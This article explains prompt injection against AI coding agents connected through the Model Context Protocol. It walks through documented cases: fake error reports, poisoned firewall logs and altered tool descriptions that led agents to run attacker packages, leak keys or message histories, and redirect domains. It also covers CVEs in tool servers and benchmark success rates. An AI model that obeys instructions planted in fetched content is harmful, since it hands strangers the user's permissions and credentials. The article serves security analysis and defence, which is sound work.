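# Prompt injection in tool-connected AI agents: who is responsible for the design

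## How AI agents connect to tools, and what prompt injection is

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions, such as reading files, querying databases or running commands. Many developers now connect their agents to outside services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These connections bring in text that strangers wrote, which a model can mistake for instructions. Security researchers have shown that planted text can lead an agent to run an attacker's program on its user's computer. Several vendors responded to their reports by saying that the product works as intended, which leaves unresolved who should change what.

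Before MCP, each pairing of an AI application with a data source needed its own connector. Ten applications and fifty services could need five hundred connectors, according to *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025). With a common protocol, each application and service needs to support only one standard. Anthropic made the same case when it announced the protocol in November 2024, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, and adoption grew quickly. A year later, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers and listed ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that had adopted the protocol. In July 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by the protocol's two lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky,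 2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads overstate use, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent in a code editor to summarise the open error reports for a web shop. The reports are stored in an error-tracking service such as Sentry, which collects details of crashes from running software. The developer's request reaches the service through the language model, the client application (here the editor) and a tool server, which offers the service's functions in MCP's format. The official Model Context Protocol (2026) overview uses much the same example, with Visual Studio Code connecting to Sentry's server. In the overview's terms, the editor is the "host", which creates a separate "client", a small connector, for each server. "Client application"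 here means the host together with its connectors.

Before the developer types anything, the client application requests a list of tools from each connected server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the parameters it accepts. The application merges these lists and makes them available to the model. Servers can also offer resources (data such as files or database records) and prompts (reusable templates for requests).

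The application adds the developer's sentence to the conversation, along with the standing instructions from the application's maker and the tool descriptions, and sends all of this to the model. Everything the model receives is called its context. Because the model has no direct connection to Sentry, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function for listing errors and fills in the parameters, perhaps the project name and the status "open". The client application extracts the tool call from the model's output and sends it to the right server as a JSON-RPC message, a common format for asking another program to run a function. Before sending it, the application can ask the user for approval or check a stored policy. Gaire and colleagues treat this step as the main checkpoint because every action the model requests has to go through it.

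The server queries the service and returns the result, in this case as text. The client application appends that text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model uses the longer conversation to write its summary or, if the summary requires more detail, another tool call, which repeats the process.

Nothing has gone wrong in this example, but the error reports are now in the same context as the developer's own words, and a report may include whatever a visitor to the shop had typed when the page failed.

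### Local processes and remote services

A client application can reach a tool server in two ways. One is the STDIO transport. According to the Model Context Protocol transport specification, the application launches the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. A local server like this typically has one client application. The usual example is a server that lets an agent read and write files on the user's disk.

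The other transport, Streamable HTTP, uses ordinary web connections. The server runs on the provider's computers, serves many client applications at once, and can require an access token to determine whose data a request can access. Sentry's official server works this way. The same editor can use both kinds of connection, so one conversation can draw on a remote error tracker and a local file server.

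Jaiswal (2026) recalls in *MCP 2026-07-28* that Anthropic originally designed MCP for a single application talking to a server process on the same computer. Park (2026) explains in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* that the protocol therefore had little need for its own authentication, since whoever was using the application already had full access to the machine. A server open to the internet faces other attackers, and the July 2026 revision of MCP tightened authorisation for that case. A flaw in a remote server exposes the data and functions behind it, whereas a local server is a program running on the user's own computer.

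### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that a model reads as material but follows as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its maker's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something it will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The indirect form is much more serious in agents, because a model with tools can take actions as well as give a wrong score.

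The comparison with SQL injection in the article's title helps explain why prompt injection is hard to prevent. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and for years attackers typed fragments of it into web forms and got databases to run them. Developers learned to use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's request and the text of an error report are both earlier tokens in that sequence. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

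Model developers try to supply the missing distinction. Chat software labels each stretch of text with its source (the application's maker, the user or a tool), and developers train models to rank the sources. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, describe the resulting "instruction hierarchy", in which the maker's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool's output. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing enforces them beyond the model's trained tendency to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly classes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not "a hard security boundary".

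Researchers can measure how far models rely on the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to identify which source a model was attributing a piece of text to. They found that the way a text sounded affected this attribution more than its label did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest, which is good evidence that the confusion affects the outcome. Outsiders can't use such classifiers on the leading commercial models because they lack access to the models' internals. Even so, Edelman and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, could mistake text from a tool for a message from the user.

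Training has helped models resist plain attempts. In one test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injected commands worked in 0 to 2% of tries on every model except a small open one, where they worked in 26%. Even 2% is high for a security control, because an attacker can easily plant the same text in many places. The researchers also cite work in which human testers eventually broke models that had near-perfect scores on standard safety tests. They suspect that much of the resistance comes from recognising familiar attacks, which would leave a model exposed to unfamiliar ones.

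David C proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the traditional name for a high-privilege program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this problem, but David C considers language models inherently confusable and says that whoever connects one to tools should assume an attacker may at some point get to use those tools.

### Code execution and the user's permissions

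The worst of the common outcomes is code execution, in which an attacker runs a program or command of their choosing on someone else's machine. What the attacker can reach depends on permissions, which operating systems attach to a user's account and which a program normally inherits from the program that started it. When the developer opens the editor, it can read whatever the developer can read, and any command run by the agent in the editor, or any local tool server the editor starts, has the same rights. On a programmer's laptop, those rights typically extend to source code, saved passwords, cloud access keys and the company's internal network. The operating system doesn't record whether the developer wanted the command or a stranger's text prompted it.

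A sandbox can narrow this by limiting which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. Phone apps and browser tabs normally run in a sandbox, but programming tools on desktop computers often do not, partly because they are used to change files and run other programs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that "tools represent arbitrary code execution" and that applications must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool. It adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles. Separate MCP security guidance says that makers of client applications should warn users that local servers run with the client's privileges, and should run those servers in a sandbox. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a maker can decline to take either measure and still comply.

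### The vocabulary of flaws and reports

A trust boundary is a line in a system where a program must check its input because one side is less trustworthy than the other. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, advises organisations to place agents, plugins, models and end users in different trust zones, so that a privileged model does not accept what a public-facing plugin sends without checking it. In the error-report example, the boundary should lie between the reports and the developer's instructions, but the model's context does not firmly separate them.

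A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers and situations its product should withstand. The vendor might exclude attackers who can edit files on the user's computer, reasoning that they can already do harm without exploiting the product.

A newly found flaw may receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can track it under the same number. For example, CVE-2025-49596 identifies a code execution flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers. The NSA notes that version 0.14.1 fixed it. A severity score, most often from 0 to 10, rates how much harm a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it. Organisations use these scores to decide what to repair first.

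In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, within limits it sets. Those limits tend to follow the company's threat model. If a report describes a situation outside that model, the company may rule that the effect is intended behaviour, meaning that it follows from the design and is not a vulnerability. The researcher may then get no payment, and users may get no CVE and no fix.

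### Who governs MCP, and who else is involved

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it as an open-source project in November 2024. In July 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced a formal procedure for changing the specification, in which anyone may submit a written proposal for maintainers to review. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also houses the Linux kernel, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded it, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Anthropic donated MCP to the new foundation and said the project's governance model would not change.

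The Model Context Protocol project's published rules give final authority to two lead maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove the core maintainers who steer the specification. Only lead maintainers may propose changes to these rules, and a change needs the votes of two thirds of the core maintainers and the consent of a Linux Foundation entity. Seats belong to individuals, and none is reserved for a company. In April 2026, the project introduced its new lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff and its new core maintainer, Clare Liguori, as an engineer at Amazon Web Services (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Another core maintainer, Nick Cooper, spoke for OpenAI at the foundation's launch. Someone who wants the protocol changed therefore has to persuade the maintainers rather than Anthropic as a company, although both lead maintainers,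 Delimarsky and Soria Parra, work at Anthropic.

The maintainers are only one of the parties with a hand in the developer's request:

- Protocol maintainers write the specification and oversee the official software kits.
- Client application makers build the program that holds the model's context, asks for approval and starts local servers.
- Tool providers publish the tool servers or run the services behind them, as Sentry does.
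- Registries list servers so that others can find them. MCP has an official one. Gaire and colleagues compare such listings with npm and PyPI, the package collections for JavaScript and Python, whose operators strengthened their checks after attackers had used them to spread malicious software.
- Deployers install the agent, connect its tools and set its permissions. In a company this may be the IT department.
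- Users type the requests and answer the approval prompts.

These roles overlap. A developer who sets up an agent on a personal laptop is both its deployer and its user. Anthropic makes client applications and employs both lead maintainers of the protocol, who can veto changes to it. It also published ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub when it launched the protocol.

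## How planted text leads to code execution through a tool call

A stranger who types into a web shop's form has no access to the developer's laptop. Four things have to happen before the stranger's words can run a command there:

1. The words enter an agent's context, usually inside something the agent fetched.
2. The model takes them as an instruction, or as a good enough reason to act.
3. The model writes a tool call that would carry the instruction out.
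4. The tool acts on the call, with the permissions of the user who started the agent.

The attacker acts only at the start. After that, the client application, the model and the tool all work normally, so the attack requires no break-in. Blocking any one of the four steps stops the attack.

### Where the text can sit

Tool results are the simplest way to get planted text to an agent. When an agent requests error reports, support tickets or email from a server, other people wrote much of what comes back. An attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere that an agent will later read. In the security company LayerX's report on Claude Desktop Extensions, that place was a calendar entry.

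Web pages reach the model in the same way, but the attacker may own the whole page and can hide text from human visitors. *Agentjacking* (2026), an essay on the blog Yage, describes a test by the security company Backslash in which an agent in the code editor Cursor used a tool to collect a page's metadata, read the hidden text along with it, and ran a command that sent the user's keys to a remote server. Project files can carry instructions too. The essay cites a study of rules files, which tell an agent how to work on a particular project. Instructions hidden in these files succeeded in 69% of attempts when Cursor ran Claude 4 and in 77% when it ran Gemini 2.5 Pro.

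A tool's description, which the server's publisher writes, is a less obvious place for planted text. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 experiment in which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how a dishonest publisher could exploit this. The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a second server whose only tool offered a random fact of the day. The second server later changed the tool's description to instruct the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker's number through the WhatsApp server. The demonstration ended in stolen messages, not code execution, but it showed that one server's tool description can steer an agent's calls to another server's tools.

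A larger test, MCPTox, covered 45 live servers and 353 real tools. According to the Yage essay, the attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, and no model refused as many as 3% of them. At least 24% of attempts therefore failed without the model refusing. These failures offer little reassurance, because a model that ignored or mishandled a malicious instruction without identifying it as malicious could still carry out a similar one later.

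An attacker who wants to use a tool description must first get a server onto the user's list or take over one already there. That may not be difficult. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from an online repository without checking its integrity. Attacking through a tool result is easier still, because a user who connects only honest servers from reputable companies can still receive a stranger's text through them.

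### From a sentence to a tool call

Plain injected commands rarely worked on most models in Ye and colleagues' tests, but those commands looked like attacks. The version that works reads like a diagnostic step, the kind of text an agent would normally find when investigating a fault. Barak Sternberg, who led research on planted error reports at the start-up Tenet Security, told TechSpective (2026) that people commonly imagine the attacker typing "forget your instructions" instead.

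Sternberg's team also tried to prevent this by telling the agents in their standing instructions that tool output was untrusted, but the agents still ran the planted code. Sternberg's explanation is that the agent reaches the harmful step as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it does not apply the warning about outside data. This is an interpretation, not a measured result, but it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that how a text sounds matters more than how it is labeled.

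Warnings sometimes help. When Maloyan and Namiot added a sentence to the standing instructions that forbade passing data between tool servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of attacks that crossed from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. This may be because their sentence named an action to avoid, whereas Tenet's required the model to judge where an idea had come from.

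Once the model has accepted the planted step, it chooses a tool as it would for any other step. It can use the tools of every connected server, so text from one server can lead it to call a tool on another. Coding agents normally have a tool for running commands because they need one to build programs, test them and install missing packages. Running a diagnostic program is also an ordinary part of repairing software, so the resulting tool call looks much like the others.

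The tool then acts with whatever access it has. In a demonstration in Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an attack through an agent encrypted every email address in a customer database with the attacker's key. The security company points out that without the agent, the same text "sits in a database row forever, doing nothing".

Code execution can happen at this last step in two ways. The tool may be built to run commands, in which case it has worked as designed. Or it may have a narrower purpose, such as managing files, but contain a coding error that lets a badly chosen parameter do more than the programmer intended. A tool provider can fix a coding error, but it's much less clear what anyone should fix when a tool built to run commands runs one that the model sent.

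### When running commands is the tool's job: the agentjacking study

The best-documented case of a tool working as designed but serving an attacker comes from a study that Tenet Security published in June 2026 under the name "agentjacking". Tenet sells protection against rogue agents and launched publicly that month, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result, but its claims are specific enough to examine individually.

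The study used error reports like those the developer in the web-shop example wanted summarised. Sentry gives its customers a key to put in their websites so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key is public by design and lets anyone who has it submit reports but not read them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that the researchers submitted a fake error containing repair advice formatted to look like Sentry's own. When a developer asked an agent to deal with the open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's tool server, read the advice and ran the recommended command, which downloaded a package Tenet had written for the test. According to Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), the package confirmed that it could reach credentials such as cloud access keys and sent limited metadata back to the researchers.

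Tenet tested this attack on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the tests covered Windows, macOS and automated build systems in the cloud. There was nothing for security software on the machines to flag, because the developer had authorised the agent, the agent had permission to query Sentry, and developers routinely download packages.

Three numbers from the study have travelled widely, and they count different things.

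The 85% success rate is a share of attack attempts. Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports it for the most popular agents combined, including the three named above. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, reports it for Claude Code alone, but that article's byline is "Forkast mind", which may be an AI writer, so Muncaster's account deserves more weight. Neither article gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent, so readers cannot tell whether one product did better than the others. Propelex says the other 15% failed because the agents happened to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that is right, those attacks were stopped by the agents' settings rather than the models' judgement.

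Tenet found valid public keys for 2,388 organisations by looking from outside. These organisations would accept a fake report from a stranger. The count doesn't show how many have developers who let an agent read those reports, and an organisation without such an agent has little to fear from this attack. A public key is also little evidence of carelessness, because publishing it is how the service works.

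The count of more than 100 is the strongest evidence of the three because it concerns agents that ran the test code. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing". Hackread describes the same result as AI assistants at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company valued at about $250 billion. An organisation may have many agents, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. It is also unclear whether the organisations had agreed to take part. Propelex calls them "consenting", but Tenet's summary does not. Consent would make the test easier to defend, but participants might then have set up their agents specially for it. If the agents were doing their normal work, the result is better evidence of everyday exposure.

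None of these figures is a count of victims. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack*, it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique outside research.

### Sentry's reply

Accounts of the study give different dates for its disclosure. Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026 and dated its own post 9 June. Muncaster's article appeared on 11 June, so other accounts are wrong to date the first publication to 12 or 17 June. According to Hackread, Tenet's validation period ended on 17 June.

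Sentry acknowledged the report on the day it arrived but declined to fix the root cause. In the fullest account of the reply, from Hyrax (2026), Sentry said that the problem was "technically not defensible" and that model vendors run middleware against it, meaning software that inspects what passes between the model and its sources. CPO Magazine instead interpreted this as advice that middleware is the only defence. In both versions, Sentry expected the protection to come from somewhere other than its own handling of incoming reports.

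Sentry added a filter that blocked one specific string of text from Tenet's tests. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes this as treating the symptom, since an attacker can get past such a filter by rewording the same advice. This account of the exchange comes from Tenet. The Yage essay noted in mid-June that Sentry had made no statement of its own.

Sentry's position that the problem is "not defensible" has a solid technical basis for the intake of reports. The service has to accept crash reports from strangers' browsers, and those reports contain free text. No rule can reliably separate an honest description of a fault from a dishonest one, though a human developer reading the dishonest one might well be suspicious and move on. Sternberg accepts that Sentry cannot patch the problem away. But Sentry's position covers only its own part of the path. It leaves open whether the agent had to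 treat the text as advice, and whether the agent had to be able to run a command straight after reading it.

Tenet's later work suggests that the problem is not limited to Sentry. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the company presented an attack it called "ghostjacking", which Coker (2026) describes in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Cloudflare's firewall blocks suspicious web requests and logs them word for word. An attacker can therefore plant text in the log by sending a request that the firewall will correctly block. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the blocked requests, the agent read the planted text and changed the company's domain settings so that web traffic and email went to the attacker. Tenet reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten on Cloudflare's recommended configuration.

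The same presentation included false alerts in Datadog, a monitoring service, which led Claude Code to run code and expose cloud credentials. In another test, on Sentry, the planted text first reached Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Seer adopted the fake repair as its own finding, and a coding agent acted on it because it trusted Seer. A careful reader of the conversation would then have seen a recommendation from Sentry's software, with no sign that it came from a stranger.

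Coker's article opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but this estimate is weaker evidence than the demonstrations. It is based on the fact that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. Those figures don't show how many of the companies have connected an agent to either product, let alone one that can change settings or run code.

### When the tool has a coding error: the MCP Git server

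Most developers use Git to record successive versions of their code. The MCP project publishes a small server that lets an agent work with Git, for instance to compare two versions of a file. It is a reference server, an example for other programmers to learn from and copy. Its functions have limited purposes, and none is meant to run arbitrary commands.

In January 2026 the security company Cyata described three flaws in this server:

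- CVE-2025-68143 lay in the function for creating a new repository, the folder in which Git keeps a project and its history. The function accepted any location on the disk, including places the user had never meant the agent to touch.
- CVE-2025-68144 affected the functions for comparing and switching versions. They handed text from the tool call directly to the Git program, which can read some values as options that alter its behaviour and not as names.
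- CVE-2025-68145 undermined a safety setting. A deployer could restrict the server to a single repository, but the server did not check that later calls stayed inside it.

Cyata found that an attacker could use these flaws to execute code if the agent also had access to a server that could write files. The attacker would not need to connect to either server, because text in a document the agent read, such as a project's README, could lead the model to supply the harmful parameters.

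All three are old kinds of mistake. Programmers have known for decades that a web application must check any file path or option that a visitor supplies. A tool server has to treat every parameter as if an attacker had typed it, because the model may pass on values that a stranger chose. There is therefore a trust boundary between the model and the tool, as well as between the model and the outside world. Someone writing a local server might understandably overlook the first boundary, since the server's only caller is a model working for the person who owns the computer.

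The same reasoning applies to much older software. Trend Micro warns that agents can make dormant vulnerabilities reachable. Many known bugs in internal systems go unexploited for years, often because outsiders can't send those systems input. An agent that reads public text and can call an internal system gives outsiders a way to do so.

Coding errors like these can be fixed with ordinary software updates. Cyata reported its findings in June 2025. Version 2025.9.25 of the Git server removed the function for creating repositories, and version 2025.12.18 added the missing checks on options and paths. A stranger's text may still lead a model to make the bad call, but the updated server rejects it. The agentjacking case had no equivalent safeguard, because the command tool could not distinguish the attacker's package from any other. The fixes took roughly three and six months, and they protect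 only people who install the new version. Programmers who had copied the example into their own servers would have to find and correct the same mistakes there.

### Does the protocol itself add risk?

Both failures can also happen without MCP, because developers can connect a model directly to a set of functions, and planted text can reach it through those. In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot compare agents with and without MCP to measure whether the protocol makes matters worse. The comparison is useful because most work on the subject only catalogues attacks.

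They argue that the specification has three weaknesses that careful programming of individual servers cannot fix. A server declares its own capabilities, and the client application cannot check that claim against any authority. The specification sets no boundary between servers connected to the same application, so a result from one can influence calls to another. It also allows "sampling", in which a server asks the client application to have the model complete text that the server can present as coming from the user. None of the three client applications they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed users the difference.

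The researchers assembled 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two established collections of tests for agents, and wrote 137 new ones aimed at features of the protocol. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Each had access to tools for files, Git, databases and Slack, plus a deliberately hostile server. In the comparison condition, the same models called equivalent functions directly. Both conditions used the same planted text, prompting strategy and network delay.

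| Type of attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a resource, such as a file | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attack crossing from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Attack through sampling | no equivalent | 67.2% | none |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

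On these figures, MCP doubled the overall attack success rate. Maloyan and Namiot summarise the increase as "23–41%", but these are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase, 16.6 points for text in a resource. They also ran attacks from existing benchmarks through MCP, where success rates were only 7 to 15 points higher than the published ones.

The attack success rate rose from 47.8% with a single attacker-controlled server to 78.3% with five servers, one of them hostile. In the five-server setup, the attack spread to the operations of other servers in 72.4% of cases. The increase is plausible, since each additional server adds tools that planted text can be used to exploit.

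It is harder to say what in the protocol caused the difference between MCP and direct calls. If the tools do the same things and the planted text is identical, the model should read nearly the same words in both conditions. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest gap to the lack of isolation between servers, but they don't describe any isolation between functions in the direct-call condition either. They also don't say whether the overall MCP figure includes the sampling attacks, which have no counterpart in direct calls. The sampling result is easier to attribute to the protocol, because those attacks depend on a feature of MCP.

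The experiment is also old. Its models date from 2024, and the researchers analysed the specification as it stood in December of that year, well before the July 2026 revision. Current models resist plain injections much better, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to today's products. The finding on whether MCP adds to the risk may still hold, but someone would need to repeat the comparison with current models to find out.

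Maloyan and Namiot also built a remedy, AttestMCP. It requires servers to prove their identity and capabilities with signed certificates, marks sampling requests with their origin, and makes the user authorise any flow of data between servers. In their tests it reduced overall attack success from 52.8% to 12.4% and typically added 8.3 milliseconds to a message. The reduction may overstate the design's effectiveness. They report that 8.7% of attacks crossing between servers succeeded under AttestMCP, but elsewhere they give the same figure for forbidding all flow between servers, which let agents complete only 61.8% of legitimate tasks. When the user was asked each time, which they describe as AttestMCP's default, 31.7% of these attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. With no restriction, agents completed 94.2%.

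They attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to planted text inside content that a legitimate server fetched, which they consider impossible for any protocol to prevent. The agentjacking attack is an example. Sentry's server could present a valid certificate and sign every message, and the signature on the fake error report would be correct, because the report did come from Sentry.

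## How starting a local tool server can run an attacker's command

Before an agent can use a local tool server, the client application has to start the server by running a command stored in its settings, so anyone who can change that command can run a program of their choice on the machine. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that many products let strangers change the command through a settings page, and that in one code editor a web page could get the agent to change it. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected".

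### Why the STDIO transport has to start a program

A remote tool server is already running, so the client application needs only a web address to reach it. A local server on the STDIO transport has no address, and its message channels don't exist until its process starts.

To start a local tool server, the application needs the name of a program and usually some arguments, such as the path of a file to open. Cantina, a security company, examined the official MCP software kits for Python and TypeScript and found that both take these values from the application, along with optional environment variables and a working folder, and pass them to the operating system.

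Neither kit checks that a program is a tool server before starting it. The application starts the program, sends it a message and waits for a valid reply. If the program isn't a tool server, the user sees a connection error, but the command has already run, as TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* explains. A check in advance would be hard to write because many tool servers are scripts run through a general-purpose program such as Python, which will also run a hostile script.

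OX calls the problem command injection, but the setting for a local server is meant to hold a command, unlike the data fields that SQL injection exploits. The TypeScript kit avoids the most common cause of command injection by starting the named program directly instead of through a shell, a command interpreter that gives certain characters special meanings. This doesn't help if the attacker can choose which program is named. In notes from a meeting on 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes, the protocol's maintainers described the design as "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

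The danger depends on where the command comes from. On a personal laptop, the user typically copies it from a server's installation guide into a settings file, and someone who can edit that file can usually run programs on the laptop anyway. Other setups let more people choose the command. If a company's agent platform has a settings page that opens in a browser, anyone who can use the page can run programs on the company's server. A project folder may contain its own settings file, written by whoever made the project. A registry may supply the command for a server that the user installs with one click. A coding agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the settings file.

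### What OX Security reported

OX's research began in November 2025, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The four researchers, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, Mustafa Naamnih, Nir Zadok and Roni Bar, first contacted Anthropic in January 2026. They went through more than 30 disclosure processes with different projects before publishing on 15 April. OX says it told Anthropic in advance that it would publish, and that Anthropic did not object.

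The company's main post, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, traces all its findings to the way the official kits start local servers. It describes four families of exposure:

- **Settings pages.** Some products with a web interface let a visitor, often without logging in, enter the command for a new tool server, which then ran on the product's own machine.
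- **Weak restrictions.** Flowise and Upsonic, two frameworks for building agents, permitted only certain programs, but some of the permitted programs could themselves run other commands.
- **Prompt injection in coding tools.** Text on a web page could lead an agent to add a tool server to its own client application's settings.
- **Registries.** A dishonest publisher could list a harmful tool server and wait for users to install it.

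A second document, OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, also lists four kinds of exposure, but it includes hidden settings instead of registries. In the products with hidden settings, the settings page offered only remote connections, but the software behind it still accepted requests for local ones. Across the two documents, OX therefore found five kinds of exposure.

The strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six production platforms, which VentureBeat says had paying customers. The researchers had not installed or configured these platforms themselves, so the result shows that at least some operators had left the setting open to outsiders in normal use. According to the advisory, the affected production servers included those of DocsGPT and LettaAI, which have both since patched them.

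For the registry test, OX submitted a harmless entry to 11 registries. Nine published it without a security review, including LobeHub and Cursor Directory. TechTalks reports that GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond. The test doesn't show how many people would have installed the entry. A review at submission also wouldn't catch a publisher who changes a server later, as Invariant Labs did in its WhatsApp demonstration.

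OX has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells software that now flags risky STDIO settings in customers' code. But outsiders can check most of the technical claims against public code, and VentureBeat reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, confirmed them independently.

### Most of the listed flaws are open settings pages

OX's main post announced ten CVEs in a table, summarised here with the statuses it gave in April. "Reported" means only that OX had told the maintainers.

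| Product | CVE | How an attacker reaches the command setting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings page | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, after logging in | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings page, no login | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Settings page, no login | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings page, after a login open to anyone | Patched |
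| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings page, no login | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings page, no login | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Weak restriction on commands | Warning added |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection, no approval needed | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hidden local setting | Patched |

The table lists ten flaws but only nine CVEs, because Bisheng and Jaaz have the same CVE number. This looks like a clerical error, since the advisory lists Jaaz under its own number, CVE-2026-30616. OX has since added Flowise and LangBot to the advisory, which now covers 12 numbered flaws. The advisory lists no CVE for LangFlow or LettaAI, two of the products OX discusses most.

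These numbers identify flaws only in products built with MCP, because the maintainers of the official kits don't regard the kits' behaviour as a flaw. OX bases its argument that the flaws share a single cause on how often the same mistake recurs. That recurrence is well supported, as the advisory lists five similar flaws that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including the one in MCP Inspector.

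Seven of the ten flaws in the table are open settings pages. An attacker who finds one fills in a form, and the server runs the command. The attacker doesn't need to deceive a language model, and the product doesn't even need to have one running. Programmers have long known not to let strangers run commands this way, and a product can prevent it by requiring a login or by not offering local servers on the page.

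Exploiting LiteLLM's flaw requires an account, so its seriousness depends on whether the operator meant to let account holders run programs on the server. Running GPT Researcher on a personal computer does not fully protect the user. OX found that a hostile web page in the user's browser could trigger a command in a copy running on the same machine.

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the only product in the table whose flaw OX classes as zero-click prompt injection. Few of the flaws listed involve tricking an AI agent, although some readers may know the disclosure mainly for that.

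### What the large numbers count

News coverage of the disclosure usually gave three figures: 150 million downloads, 7,000 servers and 200,000 vulnerable instances. They measure different things, and only the 7,000 is a count of systems OX observed.

The download figure counts how often people and automated build systems fetched software in the affected supply chain. Repeated fetches inflate it, as they do the protocol's monthly download figures. It also includes downloads by developers who connect only to remote servers or whose settings no stranger can reach. OX Security's summary page, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, instead gives 50 million in its key findings, possibly because someone dropped a digit.

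According to VentureBeat, the 7,000 are servers that OX found on public internet addresses with the STDIO transport active. A public address makes an attack possible, but a login page or a fixed list of servers may still prevent it. OX confirmed that it could run commands on six platforms, but it presumably didn't try this on thousands of other people's machines, so nobody knows what share of the 7,000 an attacker could take over. TechTalks reports more than 915 public installations of LangFlow. This smaller count is easier to interpret because the researchers could reach LangFlow's settings without an account.

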